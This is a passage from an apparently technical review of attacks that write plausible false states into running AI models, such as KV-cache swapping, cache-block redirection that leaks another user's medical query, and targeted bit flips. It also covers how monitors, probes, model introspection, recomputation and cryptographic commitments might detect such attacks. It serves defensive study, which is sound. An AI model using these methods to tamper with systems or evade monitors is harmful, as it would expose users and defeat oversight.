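| Frozen wrist image from the start | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Frozen wrist image from the grasp | 68.7% | 47.3% |

When the images were frozen from the start, the averages raised success and reduced unwanted contact, which is consistent with the claim that a neutral state is better than a wrong one. When the wrist image was frozen from the grasp onwards, the averages lowered success, probably because the frozen image still contained useful information. But when the scene image was frozen from the same point, the averages raised success from 7.3% to 76.7%.

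The averages were not fully neutral either. Under a black scene image, they increased how often the robot displaced another object, from 6.7% of attempts to 13.3%. Suh and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated the average as a valid view and acted on it, whereas the black image had made it move less.

### Safe failure and task success

Harm differs between these settings. For a model answering questions, it is usually a wrong answer that somebody may believe. For the coding agent, it is a broken safety rule, and for the robot, it is a collision, excessive speed or a dropped object. All three can fail at a task without doing harm, and the language model can do so by admitting that it does not know. Engineers call this safe failure, and measuring only task success does not distinguish it from dangerous failure.

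Missing information leads to safe failure only if the system does something harmless without it. Abstaining and stopping are usually harmless, but opening a gripper or ignoring a forgotten constraint may not be. Whether the system can also complete the task depends on whether it can get the information from another source. The models on the ice could see the current grid, so removing their notes made them safer without making them less successful. The coding agent often had no substitute for the missing record, so removing it made the agent much safer but only slightly more useful.

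The value of a safe failure also depends on how much damage an unsafe one does. When Peng and colleagues left the corrupted record in place but required approval for every action, the agent handled 54 cases correctly and none unsafely. When they removed the record without requiring approval, it handled 68 correctly and 14 unsafely. Approval is therefore the better choice if one unsafe action does more harm than one completed task does good, as it would by destroying other people's work.

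*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot safeguard designed to make this trade. It compares the camera images with the arm's movements and stops the robot if the images remain frozen. In 2,000 simulated attempts with frozen images, the unprotected robot completed its task about 3% of the time and never stopped safely in the rest. With the safeguard, it completed no tasks but stopped safely every time, after an average of two more actions once the system had detected the fault. Without the stopping rule, it continued for an average of 259 actions after detection.

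Stopping is a poor response when the information is late but still usable. When the images lagged by three frames, the unprotected robot succeeded in 76.2% of attempts. A simple rule that paused the robot whenever an image was old reduced the success rate to zero, because every image was old. Yu and colleagues' safeguard raised it to 86.0% by estimating the delay, correcting the images for it and checking the planned movements.

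## Attacks that write plausible states into a running model

The robot with the frozen camera received a plausible wrong state by accident, but an attacker could supply one deliberately. Activation injection means writing chosen values into a model's internal states while it runs. Published cases mostly target the KV cache, because the model keeps reading stored entries as it processes later tokens. If networks act confidently on plausible wrong states, inserting genuine content taken from another source should steer a model's reply, while gross corruption should produce garbled text.

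### How it differs from other attacks

Prompt injection hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page, and the model computes its states from that text as usual. Altering the weights changes the numbers the model learned in training. Activation injection changes neither the prompt nor the weights. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* that it therefore bypasses filters that inspect the input.

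| Attack | What the attacker changes | Replies affected | Where the change leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads | Those that use the text | The input |
| Altered weights | The trained model | Potentially all, until someone restores the weights | The stored weights |
| Activation injection | States computed from the input | Those that read the altered states | The states themselves, and perhaps the reply |

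An attacker could get access in several ways:

- **Control of the serving software**, the program that runs the model for its users. The operator, a rogue employee or an intruder could have this.
- **A shared cache.** Serving programs such as vLLM store the keys and values of a common opening text once and reuse them for every request that begins with it. A false entry can therefore affect many users.
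- **Faulty or attacked memory.** Bits can flip by chance, but an attacker on the same machine can also cause flips with Rowhammer, a technique that accesses rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change.

Only the first gives an attacker a free choice of values.

### Overwriting part of a conversation

In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) describe an attack they call history swapping. They asked four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters about brewing espresso. Partway through each answer, they replaced the most recent quarter, half or three quarters of the key-value cache with keys and values from the same model's answer to a question about the life cycle of a star.

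The experimenters overwrote every layer in 108 of 324 runs, and the answer changed topic only in these runs, in 64 of them (59%). Model size made little difference. Overwriting only the first or last quarter of the layers never changed the topic, although in one such run the model reached item 8 of a numbered list and then went back to item 6.

The outcome did not depend in any simple way on how much of the cache was replaced. In three runs of the 8-billion-parameter model that differed only in this amount, replacing a quarter of the cache let the model continue writing about espresso for about 800 more tokens before it switched to stars. Replacing half made it repeat "1000" until it reached the length limit. Replacing three quarters made it switch to stars immediately, although it still ended with a summary table about espresso. Genuine material can therefore cause a collapse as well as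 a change of topic.

Ganesh and colleagues ran no deletion control, such as removing or zeroing the same stretch of cache. A deletion could hardly have introduced the topic of stars, so that change must come from the inserted content. But the collapses might be due as much to the lost text as to the inserted content. The study also used only one pair of topics. The inserted stretch came from the start of the other run, so it probably included the question about stars. If so, the model may have answered a question in its history, much as it would after a prompt injection.

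### Reading another user's cache

An attacker can also swap states without changing any key or value. vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. Changing one entry in the table makes a request read another request's block. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, simulating the fault in software.

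In one test, the attacker's request read the victim's block. The victim had asked about stage 2 lung cancer and the attacker asked about flu, but the attacker's reply discussed surgery and chemotherapy for lung cancer. The victim's information appeared in the attacker's reply on all seven models. The leak is therefore possible on each model, but the test does not establish how often it would occur across different prompts.

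The borrowed block had to match the position where it was inserted. When it contained a chat's standard formatting text instead of the victim's description, the reply was only the word "I". Replacing a description and a formatting block together produced a refusal. Putting the description where a formatting block belonged revealed the diagnosis but made the reply repetitive. Each of these blocks was in-distribution, like the genuine keys that made a cache unreadable in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

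In the other direction, the victim's request read the attacker's block. The researchers built 248 scenarios from real patient messages and replaced each patient's symptoms with a harmless version of the same complaint. One patient reported crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats. The normal reply warned of a possible heart attack and urged immediate care, while the altered one discussed food and stress. Five language models judged how urgent the advice was and whether the reply fitted the patient's question. Between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered replies were less urgent but still fitted the question, depending on the model and the judge.

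Wang and colleagues ran no deletion control here either, and this matters more because losing the description of a heart attack would probably make the advice less urgent even if nothing replaced it. However, they did vary the attacker's text while removing the same description from the victim's request. The table gives the range across the five judges, combining results from all seven models.

| Attacker's description | Scenarios per model | Advice less urgent | Reply judged to fit |
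|---|---|---|---|
| Same complaint, harmless | 248 | 25.9% to 36.4% | 53.6% to 92.3% |
| Same complaint, more serious | 248 | 16.3% to 24.6% | 53.5% to 89.7% |
| Same complaint, harmless | 100 | 28.6% to 36.1% | 53.1% to 91.7% |
| Different complaint, harmless | 100 | 26.9% to 34.7% | 37.7% to 80.3% |

The first two conditions delete the same information, but their results differ by 8 to 13 percentage points, depending on the judge. That difference must come from what the attacker inserted, so the models followed the borrowed description. Changing the complaint instead of its severity altered the share of less urgent advice by at most 1.7 points, but made more replies visibly wrong for the patient. An unknown part of the remaining downgrades may come from the missing symptoms alone. The judges disagreed widely about which replies fitted, so the exact rates are uncertain.

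### One flipped bit in a shared cache

A fault in a shared KV-cache block can reach every user whose request begins with the same text. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) ran 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B. In each trial, they used software to flip one bit of a number in a shared block, then sent several requests that used the block. In 325 trials, no reply changed. In 1,899, some or all of the replies changed without a general collapse, and in 176 the replies collapsed into repetition or nonsense.

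Flipping the top exponent bit, which can make a number enormous, caused 127 of the 176 collapses, and flipping the next three exponent bits caused the rest. Flips in the other bits usually produced readable text with small differences, such as "Oxygen" instead of "Helium" as an example of an atom. The effect did not fade over the next 100 requests, but requests with a different opening text were unaffected.

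A changed reply can still be correct. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (November 2026), Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how many correct replies became wrong when they flipped either the sign of a number or the largest bit of its mantissa in 30 randomly chosen places. The table shows the mantissa-bit results, and the sign results were nearly the same.

| Task | Correct replies that changed | Correct replies that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
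|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple choice | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

The trivia figure of 59% includes some correct answers with unusual spelling or wording, and the researchers lowered it to 47% after reading the answers themselves. Some of the changes are no larger than ordinary variation. Processing the requests in different groups alone changed 11% of the programming replies, without making any wrong, and made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong.

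Almost all the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes got wrong even without a fault, which the researchers identified by having it answer each question 16 times. These questions accounted for all 204 harmful cases in the trivia task and 627 of 659 in the multiple-choice task. The flips apparently changed the outcome of close decisions rather than planting a particular answer.

The two studies support the idea that gross corruption is easier to notice than small errors. They provide little evidence about whether a model follows plausible content from another source, because flipping one bit of a number doesn't introduce any such content. Neither study included a deletion control. Setting the number to zero would probably do about as much harm as the mantissa and sign flips did, because it would change the number by more than the mantissa flip and by less than the sign flip.

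Random faults in a cache do little damage on average. When Huang and colleagues flipped bits in the caches of three models, accuracy on science questions fell by 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points.

### Gross corruption without garbled text

An extreme value can also produce a reply that looks normal. In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) studied models that reply with a single label, such as an answer option or a question category. For each label, they selected a place in the cache and flipped one bit there, pushing the cached number far out of range. In five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this produced the chosen label in 97% to 100% of cases, whatever the question. In the example whose probabilities they report, the chosen label also received most of the probability.

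This contradicts the idea that gross corruption is easy to see, at least for one-word replies, which are too short to contain visible nonsense. The extreme value also did not act like missing information, because the model became confident in one answer instead of uncertain. Al Nahian and colleagues did not test setting the same number to zero. Range clipping would probably stop this attack.

Hossain and colleagues set some cached keys to zero, added noise to them or rotated them. In Llama-2-7B, zeroing left accuracy unchanged and lowered perplexity by 43.1%. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average cross-entropy loss, so it falls when the model gives the tokens being scored more probability. The researchers interpret the drop in Llama-2-7B as overconfidence. In GPT-2 Medium, rotation raised perplexity by 130.6% and lowered accuracy by 16.7%.

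Overconfidence after a deletion would count against the premise that networks hedge when a signal is absent. But the evidence is weak, because these main results for zeros and rotation come from different models, and the experiments were small. Zeroing a key is also not a true deletion, because the key still gets an attention score, which is zero, and its value stays in the cache. If the other tokens score −2, the zeroed one receives about seven times as much attention as each of them.

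### How realistic the access is

History swapping requires reading and writing the cache, either in storage or as it moves between machines. Someone who controls the serving software can do this, but could also rewrite the prompt or reply directly and choose the exact words. Tampering with the cache makes sense mainly if others log prompts and check the weights but not the cache.

Attacks on memory need less privileged access but depend more on chance. Wang and colleagues used Rowhammer on a desktop computer whose memory was known to be susceptible. Within 90 minutes per attempt, they leaked a victim's content in 3 of 10 attempts and altered a victim's reply in 8 of 10. They used privileged software to put the table in a vulnerable part of memory and paused the model during the attack, which an ordinary user could not do. Al Nahian and colleagues also physically flipped a chosen bit in the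 cache of a single request on a workstation graphics card.

Nobody has demonstrated a physical bit flip in a long-lived shared block. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura, such an attack needs a vulnerable type of graphics memory, strangers sharing the same card, and flips that escape error correction. With error correction on, one experiment on such a card produced 94 detected errors and one undetected error. Researchers have not shown Rowhammer flips on cards with high-bandwidth memory, which many AI data centres use. Yamamoto and Matsuura rate the severity of the vulnerability they describe at 5.3 out of 10, or 2.5 if the attacker causes only unnoticed changes, because the attacker cannot choose which replies go wrong or what they say.

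A capable attacker may choose a target other than the cache. Other researchers have used Rowhammer to gain general write access to a graphics card's memory, which lets an attacker change the weights and much else stored there. An attacker with no access to the machine can try prompt injection.

Attackers may find it more practical to exploit flaws in the software that manages a shared cache. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, found that an ordinary user of vLLM could make other users' requests read the wrong cached text, without any hardware fault and for less than a dollar. The software identified stored text by a short code, and an attacker could construct a different text with the same code. vLLM has since fixed this flaw. Its maintainers declined the bit-flip report in April 2026 because they considered the threat implausible, but in September they confirmed that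 the redirection of cache blocks was a vulnerability.

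## Detecting a replaced state

An attacker who makes a model read another user's cache block inserts ordinary numbers that the model itself computed, so no test of those numbers alone can reveal the swap. Suppose a monitor checks one component's activation and raises an alarm at certain values. If the swapped activation comes from a randomly chosen ordinary input, it takes those values exactly as often as a true activation does. The monitor therefore flags true and swapped activations at the same rate, whichever values it uses. To detect a swap, a monitor has to compare the activation with the input or with the activations of other components.

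### Two related signals

Suppose two components produce signals *z*₁ and *z*₂. Each signal is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. The best prediction of *z*₁ from *z*₂ is then ρ*z*₂, and the error of that prediction is the residual *z*₁ − ρ*z*₂.

1. On ordinary inputs, the variance of the residual is 1 + ρ² − 2ρ², or 1 − ρ².
2. The monitor raises an alarm when the residual is more than three standard deviations from zero, which means beyond ±3√(1 − ρ²). A normal variable goes that far 0.27% of the time, so this is the rate of false alarms.
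3. An attacker replaces *z*₁ with its value on an unrelated input. The new value has the same distribution but no correlation with *z*₂, so the variance of the residual rises to 1 + ρ².
4. The alarm threshold is now only *t* = 3√((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)) standard deviations from zero. The share of swaps that raise the alarm is the chance that a normal variable lies further than *t* standard deviations from its mean.

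When ρ is 0.99, the threshold is 0.42 and the swapped residual has a standard deviation of 1.41, so *t* is 0.30 and the alarm sounds for 76% of swaps. When ρ is 0.5, the threshold is 2.60 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so *t* is 2.32 and the alarm sounds for only 2%. The table also gives results for other correlations and for an attacker who writes zero instead of a borrowed value.

| Correlation ρ | *t* | Swaps flagged | Zeros flagged |
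|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.27% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.32 | 2% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 33% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 76% | 67% |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 92% | 89% |

Checking either signal alone does not help detect the swap. The swapped *z*₁ still has a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±3 in 0.27% of cases, just as the true one does. The attacker has not changed *z*₂, so checking it gives the same result as before.

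A state set to zero is slightly harder to detect from the residual than a swapped one, because zero is closer to most predictions. In practice it may be much easier to detect, because a monitor can check for exact zeros, except in components that use ReLU, where exact zeros are normal.

A monitor can use many weak relations in place of one strong one. Suppose that other signals each have a correlation of 0.5 with *z*₁ and independent errors. Twelve of them together predict *z*₁ well enough to flag 32% of swaps, and about 148 do as well as a single signal with a correlation of 0.99. Li and Janson observed that the other neurons in a layer almost determine a neuron's value, which suggests that a monitor could easily detect a swap of one neuron.

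Swapping a larger part of the network can be harder to detect. If the attacker takes both signals from the same unrelated input, the signals keep their usual correlation, and the check flags only 0.27% of these swaps. A monitor therefore needs to check how something the attacker replaced relates to something the attacker left alone. When Ganesh and colleagues overwrote a stretch of cache in every layer with material from one other conversation, the inserted entries were consistent with each other and could conflict only with the rest of the cache and the text of the prompt.

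False alarms also limit how many relations a monitor can check. Checking each of GPT-2 small's 156 components once per token, with a false alarm rate of 0.27% per check, would produce about 42 false alarms per 100 tokens. Strong relations allow a stricter threshold. At five standard deviations, false alarms fall to about one in 1.7 million checks. The check still flags 62% of swaps when the correlation is 0.99, but only 0.01% when it is 0.5.

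### Range checks and distance measures

Range checks test one value at a time, so they cannot detect a swap. Distance measures can do better if they account for how activations vary together.

Ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the average does not. With a correlation of 0.99, the pair (1, −1) lies 1.4 from the average, which is typical, although the two signals almost never differ that much. Mahalanobis distance does take correlations into account. For two signals, its square is

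*z*₂² + (*z*₁ − ρ*z*₂)²/(1 − ρ²).

The second term is the square of the residual in standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance is 1.0 for the pair (1, 1) and 14.1 for the pair (1, −1), so a monitor that uses it would flag only the second pair. But this monitor has the same limit as the residual check. If it measures the distance of a whole layer's activation and the attacker replaces all of it, the distance is as ordinary as before.

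Comparing an activation with the original requires a copy of the original, and the choice of measure still matters. Deng and colleagues found that cosine similarity to the original did not predict whether a model could use a cache.

### Probes trained on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the input or about what the model will do. Two 2026 studies trained probes on agents under prompt injection, with malicious instructions hidden in their tool results.

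In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with 4 to 32 billion parameters as agents in a simulated bank. The attacks made the agents carry out the attacker's action in 82% to 100% of cases. A separate probe for each model read the activation where a tool's result entered the model. The probes distinguished hijacked runs from runs that stayed on task with an AUROC of 0.88 to 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

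When Zhu and colleagues set the threshold to allow 5% false alarms, the probes detected between 86% and 100% of hijacked runs. A simpler method, which compared each activation with the average direction from normal to hijacked runs, detected between 26% and 100%. A 5% false-alarm rate is high for routine use. If one step in 1,000 is hijacked, the probe raises about 50 false alarms for every true one.

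In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The probes predicted whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction, whether or not the agent obeyed it. The training data covered eight combinations of attack, agent instructions and task environment, and the test data covered 16 combinations in which all three were new. The AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979, compared with 0.46 to 0.59 for random directions. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test results to choose the best layer for each model.

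It is less clear how well a probe transfers between models. The best layer in the bank study ranged from layer 2 in Mistral to layer 53 in a Qwen model, and Zhu and colleagues did not test a probe on a different model. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by giving Qwen3-8B the text of other models' runs. Qwen's own probe then detected the injected instructions about as well as the other models' probes had. This shows that a probe on one model can detect malicious text from another model's run, but not that the probe would work on the other model's activations.

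Both sets of probes detect malicious input, not edited activations, so they may miss a swap. For example, if an attacker replaces the cached description of a heart attack with that of a harmless complaint, neither the prompt nor the cache contains a malicious instruction.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) examines the traces that edited activations leave. After researchers injected a false belief about what the user had requested, the model wrote fluently and reasoned competently about the wrong subject. Its attention focused more than usual on the subject the user had requested. The injected activations, however, lay outside the natural range, though less so when the injection was subtler. In general, an adversary who knows how a monitor works can often evade it.

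### Asking a model whether it notices

A model might itself detect that someone has altered its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this in several of Anthropic's Claude models with a method called concept injection.

1. The researcher records the model's activation just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activation for other words. The difference is a vector that represents bread.
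2. The prompt explains that the researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so in some trials. It then asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. The researcher multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
4. Another model judges the reply. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly.

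Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's publicly released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so a monitor that runs on every request would need a much larger test.

The model did not report most injections, even when they clearly affected its reply. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Strong injections often produced garbled text. Random vectors had to be about four times as strong as the concept vectors before the model reported any of them, and even then it reported only 9 in 100.

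The model also did much worse when the prompt did not tell it what to look for. When the researcher asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model answered yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without one, but only 2 of 50 replies gave any sign that it had recognised the concept. People using a model that someone has tampered with would normally have no reason to ask even this question.

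### How the reports arise

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026) traced these reports to parts of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. With the standard prompt, the model reported some injections and had a false-alarm rate of 0%. The base model, which had not been trained as a chat assistant, reported injections about as often when there was one (40% to 42%) as when there was none (42%).

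The researchers found two groups of features in the model's MLPs. The "gates" support the answer "No" by default. The "evidence carriers" respond more as the injection gets stronger and suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the 200 most important gates to their values without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

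Two changes made detection much more common. Chat models have a direction in their activations that makes them refuse requests, and it also seems to make them deny having thoughts. Removing it raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained, constant vector to the output of one MLP raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on 100 concepts not used in training, without false alarms. The abstract gives these gains as +53% and +75%, but both are in percentage points.

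### Detection without identification

A model can report an injection but fail to identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When Qwen reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

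*Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026) reports a similar gap in models that process both images and text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random injections, but rarely named the right concept. The study's main test of false alarms recorded three in 972 trials. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Study and model | Injections reported | Injections reported and correctly named | False alarms |
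|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same model without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | up to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | up to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Did I See It or Think It?*, Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3.3% | none |

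The rates are not strictly comparable. For example, Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent replies. They also reported rates for each layer, so the highest detection rate and the highest identification rate can come from different layers.

An injection might also simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions in Claude Opus 4.1. However, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that the effect distorts the yes-or-no test in small models, and recommends other tests for them. The effect can also appear in large models. At one setting, Qwen3-235B said in 29% of trials with an injection that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it answered yes when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than it gave either of these answers at the same setting, so a tendency to say yes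 explains only part of the result.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that the original test cannot separate "someone altered my activations" from "something is unusual", because both are true in the same trials. They added trials in which they left the activations unaltered but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. In these trials, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought. When asked to choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and neither, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered "neither".

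*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and is not just a direct translation of the change into words. This is partly a dispute about definitions. The practical problem for security is that if an alarm also sounds for strange prompts, the operator cannot tell from it whether anyone has tampered with the model.

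Training can make detection more reliable, but perhaps only for changes that resemble the training examples. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work in which training raised detection to as much as 95.5% on new concepts, with no false alarms. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) notes that this ability carried over only to concepts whose directions were close to those used in training. In its own tests, language models did not report injected pain states.

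### Added vectors and swapped activations

These detection rates do not apply to swaps, because adding a concept vector is a different kind of change. Suppose an activation is (10, 0) and the researcher adds the vector (0, 8). The original signal remains, and the activation's length rises from 10 to 12.8. If an attacker instead replaces the activation with (0, 10) from another input, the length stays at 10. The swap is the bigger change, but later layers cannot measure it because they never receive the original activation.

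The gates and evidence carriers in Gemma respond to the strength of the added vector. This makes them more like a check for unusual activations than a test of whether an activation fits the input. A swapped activation has the usual strength, so it may not affect them in the same way.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) comes closer to an attack on the cache. The researchers added concept vectors while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B read the first part of a conversation and stopped adding them before it answered, so the model could detect the injection only from its cache entries. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the model reported 0.3% of injections by default and 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how a model might introspect. The cache entries still came from activations with an added vector rather than from another genuine run.

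### Making a model accept words it did not choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether an injected state can hide a change. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. When Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say "bread", it normally called the word an accident.

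The researcher then repeated the test with the vector for "bread" added while the model read the original sentence. In many of these trials, the model accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for having thought of it. Vectors for unrelated words did not have this effect, and neither did the "bread" vector when it was added after the forced word. The model apparently compares the word with a record of what it had been about to say, and the injection changes that record.

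G. and Lindsey (2026) obtained the same kind of result in *From Simulation to Enaction* by swapping real states between prompts. They gave Llama 3.1 70B pairs of prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The model had to answer and then say whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. Before it gave this verdict, they replaced the cached keys and values of one prompt with those of the other.

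The swap changed the verdict in both directions. When the model had freely chosen a food, swapping in the cached request for haggis could make it wrongly label its answer as prefilled. This worked in all eight subject areas, although the best moment for the swap varied. In the opposite test, the researchers prefilled the answer to the open question with text about haggis, then swapped in the cached request for haggis. Before the swap, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 in the five areas tested. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 in four areas and 0.16 in the fifth.

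The model compared its answer with a separate record of the request, which is the kind of comparison a detector needs. But the researchers could change the record, and the model treated the new one as true. Its verdicts were correct for the prompt that the cache now represented. The experiment did not test whether the model would have detected the swap if asked about its cache instead of its answer.

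A model's output probabilities can change even when the model does not mention the interference in its reply. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in the answers of 19 open models with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", as the models wrote them. In every model, the surprisal (the negative logarithm of a token's probability) of the tokens after a replacement rose on average, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. Yet the models reported a substitution in fewer than 0.1% of replies. When they commented on the odd word, they usually called it a typo, a joke or the user's mistake.

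A monitor outside the model could watch for such rises in surprisal, but these replacements were easy cases. "Scarf" is obviously wrong in place of "the", and between 62% and 97% of each model's replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the word. A plausible replacement would probably cause a smaller rise. Cetoli also measured averages over many replacements, not how reliably a monitor could detect a single one.

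### Recomputing the state

A more direct approach is to check where the state came from. The input and the weights determine every activation apart from small rounding differences, so a second run on the same text should give almost the same numbers. In terms of the two-signal example, the correlation between the two runs is almost 1, and even swapping a whole layer leaves a large residual. The second run has to happen on a machine the attacker does not control. It also has to start from the original text, because a run from the stored cache would reuse the same false entries.

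Yamamoto and Matsuura found that two untampered runs can produce different text if the server groups requests differently, so the comparison must allow for some variation. It is safer to compare the activations, or the probabilities of the tokens in the original reply, and allow for rounding.

Recomputation requires a second copy of the model and a second run for every reply. Checking a random sample takes less compute but gives weaker protection. An operator who checks 1% of replies has a 1% chance of catching an attacker who alters one reply, a 63% chance if the attacker alters 100, and a 95% chance if the attacker alters 300. This may be enough to discover a long campaign, but it would not protect a patient who receives the only altered reply.

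Software can check stored cache blocks with less computation by using a hash, a short code computed from a block's contents. It saves the hash when it writes the block, then recomputes and compares it when it reads the block. This would reveal a flipped bit, but not the redirected blocks in the attack by Wang and colleagues, since the other user's block also has a valid hash. To detect that attack, the hash must also cover the request and position that the block belongs to.

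### Cryptographic commitments

These safeguards work for an operator who can run the model and inspect the cache. A customer who sends prompts to someone else's server usually can do neither. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for the server to prove that it ran the model correctly. Zero-knowledge proofs can verify a whole run without revealing the weights, but for large language models they take minutes of the server's time per query. Another method, TOPLOC, stores a compact record of the last activations, but the customer still has to repeat the run, which requires the weights and a powerful graphics card.

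TensorCommitments instead makes the server commit to its activations, so that it cannot change them later. The basic idea works as follows.

1. The server finds a polynomial that passes through its activations. If the activations at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 5 and 10, the polynomial is *X*² + 1.
2. It sends the customer a short commitment, which is an encoded value of the polynomial at a secret point that neither side knows.
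3. The customer asks for the activation at position 2. The server answers 5 and computes a proof from (*X*² + 1 − 5)/(*X* − 2), which equals *X* + 2.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment. If the server had answered 6, the division would have left a remainder, and the server could not have produced a valid proof.

The actual method uses polynomials with several variables, so that layers and other dimensions of the data keep their structure. Using two variables instead of one also cut the time needed to find the polynomial for 4,096 numbers from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds. On LLaMA 2, the method added 0.97% to the server's running time, and the customer's checks took 0.12% of the time needed to run the model.

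The low overhead comes with several limits. A trusted party has to create the secret point and keep it hidden, since anyone who knew it could forge proofs. The customer also checks only some layers, which the method chooses for their importance to the output. If the choice were random and covered 8 of 32 layers, an attacker who altered one layer would escape detection three times out of four. Baser and colleagues therefore give only a statistical guarantee that the output is correct, and it depends on which layers the customer checks.

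The commitment proves only that the server has not changed an activation since committing to it. If an attacker swaps the activation before the commitment, the server commits to the false value and can later prove that this is the value it committed to. Baser and colleagues state that these checks do not establish where the committed numbers came from (their provenance). To detect the swap, the customer would also have to check that each layer's output follows from its input.

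Even a complete proof of the calculation would not reveal false information in the input. A robot that correctly processes a frozen camera image, or an agent that correctly processes an outdated note, passes every test that repeats or verifies the calculation. The safeguard by Yu and colleagues could detect the frozen camera because it compared the images with the movements of the robot's arm, which the fault had not affected.
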